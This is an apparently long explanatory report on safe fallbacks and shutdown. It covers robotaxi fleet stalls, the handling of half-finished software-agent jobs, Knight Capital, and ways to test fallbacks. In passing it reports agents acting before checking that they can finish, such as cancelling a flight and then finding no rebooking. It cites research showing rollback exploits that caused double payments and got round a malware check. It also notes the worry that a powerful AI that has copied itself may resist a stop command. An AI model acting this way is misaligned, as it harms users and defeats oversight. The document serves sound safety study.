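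The county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s summary of a March 2026 city hearing refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure seems to count each stop as a separate car. It also records that somebody had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Without that information, the 96% isn't very reassuring, because it would include a car that blocked a junction for forty minutes and then drove away.

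Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Smith suspected that the system for ranking and assigning requests was inadequate, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers have to free blocked cars in the right order, but a system that treats each car separately cannot work out that order.

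Lost connections may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, but Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog of requests.

### How a queue gets out of control

This can happen suddenly. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one help request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 8 helpers busy. The company employs 20 to be safe.

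Then the power fails, and each car starts requesting help 20 times an hour. The company now receives 20,000 requests an hour and needs about 167 helpers to answer them. Its 20 helpers can answer only 2,400, so the backlog grows by 17,600 requests an hour.

The queue can't grow at that rate for long, because a car already waiting for help doesn't send another request. The helpers release 40 cars a minute, and each drives for about three minutes before it needs help again. The queue therefore levels off with about 120 cars moving, 20 getting help, and the other 860 waiting for more than 21 minutes each. The fleet would get close to this state in about ten minutes.

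| Requests per car for each hour of driving | Helpers needed | Cars waiting if there are 20 helpers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Hardly any |
| 2 | 17 | A few |
| 5 | 42 | 500 |
| 10 | 83 | 740 |
| 20 | 167 | 860 |

The fleet works well at two requests an hour, but at five, half the cars are stuck. The company would see no sign in an ordinary week that it was close to this limit. The request rates are invented, but one helper for 50 cars is a realistic ratio. In its letter to Markey, published with Aurora's, Waymo reports about 70 helpers on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

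Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be very expensive, since more than 140 of the 167 would have nothing to do on a normal day. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. According to its filing, Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. The company told the hearing that it had a new system for putting urgent problems first.

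In the example, reducing the requests from 20 an hour to 2 would clear the queue without more helpers. But the change applies only to power cuts. A different event, such as an earthquake that leaves rubble on hundreds of streets, could still produce a surge of requests. Marking a whole region also means that many cars act on the same piece of information, so a mistake in it would affect all of them.

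A limit on how long the car waits for an answer would be more general. If nobody answered within, say, a minute, the car would clear the junction by itself and park. The limit would also partly meet Smith's objection to the minimal risk condition, which he thinks should have a minimum standard.

### More than a hundred cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some were in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police said nobody was injured, although online videos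 appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the cars from behind.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency call system responded, and his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

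*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) also gives two hours as the longest time passengers were trapped. The reports don't establish when the last car was moving again. Apollo Go suspended service across the city and then restored it gradually, according to TechNode (2026). A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new autonomous driving permits nationwide.

The police called the cause a "system failure", and no more precise official finding has emerged. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and the company's central system had probably broken down, because a fault in the driving software was less likely to stop so many cars at once. Analysts cited by TechNode suggested that trouble with the link or the software had triggered a built-in "safe stop".

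If that is right, the fallback worked as designed in each car and still blocked roads across a city. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car eventually left the carriageway, which suggests it was physically able to move but was waiting for permission or instructions. A car that can still see and steer could follow a stored rule to reach the roadside without a connection.

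### When every car does the same thing

An exit that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe for a fleet. Other drivers can steer around a single car that loses its connection and stops, and a helper or a truck soon arrives. If a hundred cars lose their connection and stop at once, they block the routes that other drivers and the trucks would use, and they all need the same helpers. Cars in a fleet often share software, a network and a control centre, so whatever stops one of them may well stop the rest.

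Better stopping places solve only part of this problem. If each car takes up 10 metres of shoulder, a hundred cars fill a kilometre. Kröger and Brettin acknowledge that their analysis of private cars doesn't cover this case, and that the shoulder may not have enough room for several vehicles. Recovery capacity is also limited. If each took half an hour, San Francisco's 63 manual retrievals would take five crews more than six hours.

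Cars could coordinate their stops, and Kröger and Brettin mention research on "concerted" manoeuvres involving several vehicles. But coordination needs communication, which may be what has failed, so designers also need a default that works without it. For each fallback, they should ask what the streets would look like if every car in the fleet used it in the same minute. Stopping in place does badly on this test. Leaving the junction and parking in the nearest legal space does better, at least until the spaces run out.

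### Ambulances and fire engines

A blocked lane matters most when it delays emergency services. According to SFCTA's summary, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the power cut. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent long periods on hold, once for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge of requests from its cars had both caused the obstruction and delayed answers on the hotline.

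Emergency staff moved at least two of the cars themselves. Gioino reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said the staff were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo agreed at the hearing that the city relied too much on first responders for this work.

The problem also arises outside power cuts. In its warning letter of 8 July 2026, which preceded Zoox's recall announcement, NHTSA (2026) reported that in the previous months some driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, meaning an inadequate design rather than a broken part.

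In a letter, NHTSA told developers to concentrate on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. That date applies only to scheduling the meetings, although The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* presents it as a deadline for fixing the problem. NHTSA specified no penalties in the letter but said it would keep using its enforcement powers. Later in July, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to an opinion article in Streetsblog.

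One remedy is to use electronic boundaries to keep the cars away from emergency scenes. California law provides for these, and San Francisco officials expect Waymo to obey them. They should work well for a fire at a known address if the message reaches the cars in time. They wouldn't help much when the network is down or when a stopped car is already blocking the way.

Cyprus Mail reported that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Cummings also wants regulators to ensure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Koopman says that after a bad response to a power cut, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. Tying the requirements to fleet size makes sense because the length of the queue and the number of blocked streets depend on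 the number of cars.

The Streetsblog article proposes that regulators specify what a remote helper may authorise, require companies to log it, and ensure that somebody can withdraw the helper's authority quickly. These measures would have been useful in the school bus case, but not in San Francisco, where the cars were stuck because no helper had answered them. The article also calls for a reliable way for authorised people to intervene. If that included a simple control on the car, a firefighter could clear a lane without a network or a hotline, although the city would still be doing work it says belongs to the company.

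## Safe exits for software agents

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, such as databases, email accounts or stock exchanges. Many recent agents use a language model to choose their actions. An operator can close an agent in a moment, but its changes remain, and other programs and people go on using them. A stopped robotaxi is visible to the people it obstructs, but when an agent stops halfway through a job, the people who depend on its work may not notice for weeks.

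The safe state of a software agent is therefore a state of whatever it was acting on.

| What the agent acts on | Unsafe place to stop | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Money has left one account but hasn't reached the other | Both entries made, or neither |
| Files | Some files are in a new format and nobody can tell which | One format throughout, or a label on each file |
| Markets | Orders are still active and nobody is watching them | No open orders, holdings within limits, and a trader in charge |

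### 6,000 records out of 10,000

Suppose an agent is converting the renewal dates in 10,000 customer records from month-first to day-first, so that 4 March 2027 changes from 03/04/2027 to 04/03/2027. It halts after 6,000. That night, a billing program that still expects the month first reads all 10,000.

The 4,000 unconverted records cause no trouble. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, about 3,630 of the converted ones now begin with a number above 12, so the billing program can reject them as invalid. About 200, such as 5 May, read the same either way. The other 2,170 or so are dangerous because the program accepts them and bills people on the wrong date. For example, a customer due on 4 March gets a bill on 3 April.

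Running the agent again from the beginning would still leave two formats in use. The conversion swaps two numbers, so a second run would swap the first 6,000 dates back and convert the remaining 4,000.

Engineers have several ways to change this outcome.

| Method | Records after the halt | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One transaction | All 10,000 in the old format | Other programs may have to wait while it runs |
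| Checkpoint | 6,000 new and 4,000 old, but the agent can resume at record 6,001 | Billing may run first |
| Compensating actions | All 10,000 in the old format, once the reversal finishes | The reversal may halt too |
| Handover note | 6,000 new and 4,000 old, and people know which are which | Somebody has to read it and act |

A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies completely or not at all. If the agent makes all its conversions in one transaction, the database discards the 6,000 when the agent halts. But the database may have to block other programs from changing those records until the transaction ends. That is harmless for a ten-second job, but an agent that spends five seconds on each record would need about 14 hours.

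A checkpoint is a saved note of how far a job has got, or a copy of the data at that point. The agent should save its progress in the same small transaction as each converted record. If it saves the two separately and halts in between, it will convert that record again when it restarts and put the date back in the old format.

With a full copy, the company can restore the database to its condition before the job, but this also erases any changes customers made in the meantime. *DART* (2026) distinguishes a rollback that is mechanically possible from one that is semantically valid, and restoring the copy here would be only mechanically possible.

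A compensating action offsets an earlier one, such as swapping the two numbers back. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the standard pattern for long jobs, known as a saga. The designer divides the job into small transactions and gives each one a compensating action. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. This works only if the agent kept the information needed to undo its actions. Swapping numbers is easy to reverse, but if the agent had also deleted dates that looked invalid, it would need a stored copy to restore them.

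A handover note changes no records, but it can save the most work. Without one, an engineer who found that the records used two date formats couldn't tell from the date alone how to read about 3,600 of the 10,000 records. One line recording that the first 6,000 are day-first would remove the ambiguity. The note should also list anything the agent sent outside the database, any action whose outcome is unknown, and anything that must wait until the job is finished, in this case the billing program.

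Better still, the company could add a format label to every record and have the billing program read the label. The agent could then halt at any record without harm, just as a car driven slowly enough can stop safely at any point.

### What nobody can roll back

Now suppose the agent emails each customer as it converts their record. The database can discard 6,000 conversions, but the emails have already gone out. The agent can send corrections, though some customers will already have acted on the first message. Similarly, a refund is a second payment, and it doesn't cancel any overdraft fee that the first one caused.

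*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, notes that such effects often cannot literally be undone, because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it classified offered any rollback mechanism.

The simplest precaution is to leave irreversible actions until last. The agent can put its emails in a queue and release them only after it has converted and checked all 10,000 records. If it stops after 6,000, an engineer can delete the queue before any customer receives an email.

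Sometimes an agent can't tell whether an action happened. Suppose it requests a $200 payment and the connection drops before the reply. Trying again might pay twice, and giving up might leave the bill unpaid. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that an error message alone doesn't prove that nothing happened. A common solution is to put a unique number on each request so that the payment service can ignore a repeat, but this works only if the service keeps a record of those numbers. If it doesn't, the agent has to check the account before trying again, or pass the question to a person.

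Restoring a checkpoint can make this worse. An agent whose memory is restored to a point before a payment may make that payment again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security analysis of checkpoints and rollback in five agent frameworks, which demonstrated double payments, unauthorised mail forwarding and a way round a malware check. A restored agent may also regain a permission it has already used, such as a manager's approval for a single payment.

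One proposed defence, ACRFence, logs irreversible actions and applies the log whenever someone restores the agent. It protects only against repeating actions that someone has identified as irreversible.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program sent orders that it couldn't take back. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

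The program was a router, which received customers' orders and divided them into smaller ones for the exchanges. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that opened that day. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, but had not retested Power Peg afterward.

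In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody did. On the morning of 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending smaller orders with nothing to stop it.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

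While the router kept trading, Knight's technology staff searched for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The earlier version was no longer safe to run because orders still carried the flag, which then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

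Knight had no control to halt the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC found that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to the router. If the $6.65 billion of positions built up steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the router almost at once, without anyone having to find the missing code.

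To complete the exit after disconnecting the router, Knight would still have had to close the positions the router had built up. Closing them all at once could have moved prices further against the firm, so someone with the authority to trade them had to do it at a pace the market could absorb.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. The SEC's order also criticised Knight's response to an incident in October 2011, when the firm lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data to generate prices. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

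### Halting "in a safe state" under EU law

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it to intervene, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state".

A button that simply closed the record-converting agent would stop it, but not in a safe state. The supplier would also need to provide a transaction, a reversal or something else that made the stop harmless.

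But 4(e) covers only a halt that a person starts, so it doesn't require a system to notice trouble and stop itself. The whole list of oversight abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, and it covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. An agent that reformats dates for a billing department probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

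The provision also does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that it was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the provision applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. For AI covered by EU product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

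*ARC-2*, a draft framework for governing autonomous robots, cites 4(e) and distinguishes withdrawing a system's authority from physically stopping it. The distinction is also useful for software. If an operator revokes all of an agent's permissions at once, the agent can't undo its half-finished work. The operator could instead block new conversions immediately and leave the agent enough access to reverse the old ones and write a handover note. If the program itself is malfunctioning, as Knight's router was, a person or a separate program should clean up.

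### Shutdown as a handoff

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, including "generalizable shutdown and handoff methods". Critch and Krueger first define shutdown simply as the point when a system no longer exerts control over its surroundings. That could be disastrous if the system is flying an aircraft. They argue that people generally want a broader kind of shutdown, in which the system safely hands control to humans or to other AI systems.

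Critch and Krueger compare a software agent's exit with an employee leaving a company unexpectedly. Colleagues with less experience and background knowledge can take over only if they have instructions they can follow. Nearly every computer program has its own shutdown procedure, but Critch and Krueger found little technical work on methods that would carry over between systems.

They also proposed a test for safe shutdown, which would mean "entering a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". Since human testers are expensive, researchers could first use a variety of AI systems as stand-ins across many simulated tasks. For the customer records, a tester could give the halted database and the handover note to ten different agents and count how many finished the job correctly.

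Critch and Krueger warn that success on simple systems could give false confidence. A method for handing control of a car to one driver might fail for air traffic control, where several people have to coordinate as they take over. A simple command to suspend activity might also fail to stop a powerful system that had already copied itself.

Since then, researchers have developed fairly general methods for undoing an agent's work. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans a job, then runs them in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS (2026) divides the work into limited transactions and keeps a list of completed actions, which a separate "undo agent" can reverse.

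Both have critics. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the inputs for each reversal, and the model may invent them. *POLAR* objects that people can check the rollback only after it has run.

These methods meet only part of Critch and Krueger's request. Rolling back gives the next person a clean database, but they still need to know why the job stopped and whether trying again would fail the same way. A handoff may be the only exit for work that nobody can undo.

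### Ask, wait, buy time, decide

Critch and Krueger pointed to Electric Elves for general principles of handing over decisions. A research group at the University of Southern California used this set of software assistants for more than six months. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes how it worked. Each researcher had an assistant named Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations.

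The first version of the assistant learned from examples when to ask its user. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room wondering whether the user was coming. The team added a time limit of five minutes, after which the assistant decided for itself. This caused new failures. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

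The solution was to plan a whole sequence of steps in advance. In the researchers' notation, H(5)A means that the human has control for up to five minutes and then the assistant decides. The assistant can also insert a step D, which buys time by changing the arrangements, for example by postponing the meeting. It compares sequences by their expected value. Without a D step, this is

expected value = ∫ P(t) · [Q(t) − W(t)] dt,

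where P(t) is the probability density of getting a decision at time t from whoever has control, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the cost of waiting until then. A D step has a cost of its own but lowers the cost of waiting afterwards.

In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 10 and the assistant's is worth 4. The user has a 50% chance of answering within five minutes and, if they don't, a 60% chance of answering in the next 15. Five minutes without an answer lower the value of the outcome by 1. The next 15 lower it by 8 if colleagues are already waiting, or by 2 if the assistant has postponed the meeting.

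| Sequence | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 4 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, decide | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 6.5 |
| Ask, wait 20 minutes, decide | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 − 8) = 4.3 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, postpone, wait 15 minutes, decide | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 − 2) = 7.3 |

Postponing is best here, but if its penalty were 4 instead of 2, that sequence would be worth only 6.3, and the assistant should decide after five minutes. The calculation includes the penalty for every step, so it also rules out 50 short postponements where one longer one would do.

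Scerri and colleagues report that the later version made thousands of these choices and that they were consistently sensible, though this is the developers' own assessment. The method also depends on good estimates. An assistant that overrates its judgement will decide too soon, as one did when it wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. The team therefore let users forbid particular actions, which works no matter how poor the estimates are.

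Software agents can often give themselves more time, which a car on a motorway can't do. The record-converting agent could postpone the billing run until an engineer answers, so its question could wait until morning.

### Whether language-model agents stop and ask

These strategies help only if the agent recognises that it should ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradiction between two documents, that made it right to act in the first task and wrong in the second. To score on a pair, an agent had to complete the first task and, in the second, explicitly refuse or ask for clarification rather than halt silently.

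An agent that always acted, or always refused, would score zero. One that ignored the details and acted with probability p would score p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at refusing when they should.

Some agents also recognised the problem too late. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure might cancel first and then find no suitable seat. Its report that it couldn't rebook would be accurate, but the traveller would be left without a flight.

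The scores don't measure how often agents cause harm, since half the tasks asked only for information. Each model also tried each task only once, and the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents ask for help in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed or obscured several necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, 1,131 pieces in all. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a missing piece only if the question was about it. Four models each had three attempts at every task.

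| | All information given | Agent must decide when to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 86–91% | 5–39% |
| Software engineering | 67–85% | 1–9% |

These figures are the range across the four models and come from the study's detailed results; its summary gives slightly different ones. The test is severe because passing required finding every gap. On the database tasks, the best model asked questions about 61% of the gaps. If it had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps independently, it would find all four in only 14% of single attempts. So agents do ask, but the low pass rates mean that they often miss something they need.

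Agents can't solve this by asking everything at the start, either. When Trinh and colleagues gave the same model only the task description, with no chance to explore the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. An agent will often discover that it needs help after it has begun, so designers have to make it safe to stop partway through.

An agent's own uncertainty helps somewhat in deciding when to stop. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tested whether a model could use its uncertainty to tell when to pass a coding task to a stronger model. Across 257 tasks, the model was on average less certain during answers that turned out wrong, and the difference appeared within the first 5% of the answer. But between about 25% and 55% of the way through, the difference disappeared and briefly reversed, because the model was confident during some wrong answers and uncertain during some correct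 ones. A running total of the evidence was steadier than the latest reading.

Training may help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and covering the gaps, and it got better at asking questions and completing tasks. The improvement carried over between database and programming work.

Until agents are much better at this, designers can put some of the restraint outside the model. The booking system could block a cancellation until the agent has reserved a replacement flight, just as a spending limit could have stopped Knight's router. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Progent, a system that checks each action against fixed rules and can narrow an agent's permissions automatically, but needs approval to widen them. This gives a person the chance to catch a mistaken expansion before it takes effect, though a mistaken restriction will still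 delay the work.

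## Testing a fallback and judging the evidence

If a booking system is meant to block a cancellation until the agent has reserved another flight, a tester can check this by trying to cancel. A car's fallback takes much more work to check. Suppose the developer of the motorway car claims that it will always stop safely when it can't continue. A reviewer, who might work for a regulator, an insurer or the developer itself, should ask for evidence on five points.

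| What to ask for | A useful answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hazards covered | A list of causes, plus triggers such as poor visibility or grip that work for causes nobody listed | "All reasonably foreseeable hazards" |
| The end state for each | The shoulder, or the lane if the shoulder is blocked or the car can't see it | "A minimal risk condition" |
| Proof that the car can reach it | Stopping distances at every permitted speed, using measured delays and poor grip | A video of a successful stop |
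| Trigger performance | The share of real events caught, the delay, and false alarms per 1,000 km | An accuracy score on a collection of photographs |
| Recovery arrangements | Who moves the car, how soon, and how many cars they can handle at once | The number of a hotline |

The weak answers may all be true, but a reviewer can't use them to find out where the fallback stops working.

To check the useful answers, the reviewer can pick one hazard and follow it through all five rows. Scenario trees suit this job. Kröger and Brettin found them efficient but had to make many assumptions to keep the number of scenarios manageable. The reviewer could start by asking which of those assumptions anyone has tested.

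### Four ways to test

In fault injection, engineers break something on purpose and watch how the system responds. They might cut the power to a camera, delay a message by half a second, or freeze a sensor at its last reading, which is harder to detect than a lost signal because the reading still looks plausible. The team in Brunswick used this method when they put a translucent bag over the delivery van's camera. Fault injection is a good way to check that a system notices a fault and changes controllers in time. But engineers inject only the faults they think of, and the method doesn't cover cases like the motorway car, where nothing is broken.

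Testers can reproduce the motorway car's problem more closely by giving the software false information. For example, they could put a dummy under a stationary car, send its software a false report of a side impact, and see whether the car moves. This test might have exposed the weakness in the Cruise car's fallback without anyone having to predict the events that led to the wrong label.

Simulation lets engineers run thousands of dangerous cases cheaply, but a simulated road contains only what somebody modelled. If the simulator and the car's software both assume braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car can pass every run and still overshoot its stopping point on a real road that allows only 3. Engineers also can't learn from a simulator how drivers react to a car stopped in their lane unless somebody has already measured those reactions.

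Track tests use real tyres, brakes and computers, so they check the simulator as well as the car. If the simulator predicts a stop in 127.5 metres and the car takes 140, the simulated results for other speeds are suspect too. However, track tests are slow, the test team stages the surrounding traffic, and weather such as hail can't be produced on demand.

When a fallback depends on people, testing has to include them, preferably without warning. A robotaxi company could make 200 cars request help at once on a quiet night and record how long each one waits. It could also ask a fire crew to move a stopped car with the network switched off. Drills can't reproduce the fear in a real emergency. They also lose value with repetition, because a driver who has had one surprise takeover request in a simulator expects another.

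### Starting in the middle

A simple test begins with the car driving normally, then introduces one problem. On the road, a second problem can arrive while the car is dealing with the first. For example, a car that is pulling over might lose its view of the shoulder when it is halfway out of its lane. It can no longer follow its plan, and stopping there would block two lanes. Testers should therefore start some runs in the middle of a manoeuvre.

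Suppose engineers have a list of ten faults. Any of them can trigger the 45-second manoeuvre that takes the motorway car to the shoulder, and any of the other nine can then occur in any second of it. That makes

10 × 9 × 45 = 4,050 cases.

A simulator might complete the test runs overnight, but a test track with capacity for 20 runs a day would need more than six months. Engineers can use the simulator to find the worst cases and repeat only those on the track.

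Testers should give priority to problems that share a cause. Hail reduces both visibility and grip, so a test that reduces only one is easier than a real hailstorm. Testers should also start some runs just inside the edge of the recoverable region, because the backup controller is supposed to take over there.

Software agents are much easier to test this way. Engineers can halt the record-converting agent after each of its 10,000 records and partway through each one, restart it each time, and compare the finished data with the correct version.

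### Harm per hour

Kröger and Brettin cite a 2021 paper by Gyllenhammar and colleagues on when a stopped position is acceptable. Its answer depends on how often the car carries out the manoeuvre, how risky the position is, and the rate at which stops get resolved. With one more measure, how often the manoeuvre reaches its intended end state, a reviewer can estimate the harm:

harm per hour = f × [s·r·T + (1 − s)·F].

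Here f is the number of fallbacks per hour of driving, and s is the share that reach the intended end state. r is the expected harm per minute in that state, and T is the average number of minutes until the car is moving again or off the road. F is the average harm when the car doesn't reach the intended state.

The table applies the formula to two invented designs and uses the number of collisions as the measure of harm. Design A pulls over to the roadside at the slightest doubt and usually continues soon afterwards. Design B stops only when it has to, but it stops in a live lane and waits there for a truck.

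| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks (f) | 1 per 100 hours | 1 per 2,000 hours |
| Share reaching the end state (s) | 99.8% | 95% |
| Collisions per minute there (r) | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Minutes until resolved (T) | 3 | 30 |
| Collisions per failed fallback (F) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Collisions per fallback | 0.0013 | 0.082 |
| Collisions per million hours | 13 | 41 |

Design A stops twenty times as often as Design B but causes about a third as much harm. This advantage depends on quick recovery. If the remote helpers were so busy that Design A's stops also lasted 30 minutes, its harm would rise to about 40 collisions per million hours, almost the same as Design B's.

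The formula also leaves out harm from the manoeuvre itself, such as whiplash from sudden braking. If each fallback did 0.003 times as much harm as a collision, Design A's total harm would equal 43 collisions per million hours and Design B's just under 43. A developer who chooses frequent stops therefore has to make them gentle.

A log of fallbacks also omits situations in which the car should have started a fallback and didn't. If Design B overlooks one dangerous situation every 20,000 hours, and each causes half a collision on average, that adds another 25 collisions per million hours.

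*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* deals with this by using the share of collisions that the system fails to predict as its main safety statistic. It reports that this share fell from 21% to 14% "at matched recall". A reviewer should question that phrase. Recall is the share of collisions that the system does predict, so two systems with equal recall must also miss equal shares. Perhaps the systems were compared at the same false-alarm rate, but the improvement is hard to interpret without an explanation.

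### Why counts of disengagements mislead

For years, California published the number of disengagements reported by each company testing automated cars there, and journalists ranked the companies by it. A count like this roughly measures the frequency f but leaves out the rest of the formula, so it would make Design B look twenty times better than Design A.

A company can also lower its count without making anyone safer, by driving on easier roads or by making the trigger less sensitive so that the car carries on where it used to stop. A lower count may therefore not mean that the driving has improved.

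Even an accurate count of stops can leave out important information. Waymo's count after the San Francisco power cut, for example, didn't include how long each stop blocked traffic.

Disengagement counts are more useful to a company that tracks one version of its software on the same roads. If the count doubles in a week, something has probably changed.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers trigger a fallback n times in independent trials and it never fails. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is

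p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this value. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails they need about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

Design A's success rate of 99.8% allows two failures in 1,000, so its developer would need 1,500 trials without a failure to support that rate. In ordinary service, that many fallbacks would take 150,000 hours of driving. Design B needs only 60 trials without a failure to support its 95% rate, but it falls back less often, so those would still take 120,000 hours. A fallback that cars rarely use produces very little evidence on the road, so testers have to trigger it deliberately.

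If the fallback relies on a driver, 3,000 trials require about 3,000 drivers, because nobody can surprise the same person in the same way that many times. Simulated trials are cheaper, but 3,000 runs that differ only slightly in starting speed aren't independent and are closer to one trial repeated 3,000 times.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of situation in the test set. Let u be the share of real fallbacks that begin in situations the testers left out. In the worst case all of these fail, so the most that the tests can support is

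failure rate ≤ (1 − u)·(3/n) + u.

If u is 1%, 3,000 clean trials support a bound of about 1.1%, and 30,000 support a bound of about 1.01%. At that point, testers gain far more by adding new situations than by repeating old ones.

Service records can give a rough estimate of u, which can't be worked out from the tests themselves. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance of the next event being of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 2,000 fallbacks, and 20 of the causes have appeared only once, about 1% of its next fallbacks will have a cause missing from the records, and so from a test set based on them.

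This estimate assumes that the roads, weather and software stay much the same. It also depends on how finely engineers sort the causes, and it leaves out any situation the car failed to notice. It is still better than quoting 3/n alone, which treats u as zero.

### Evidence under the UN rules

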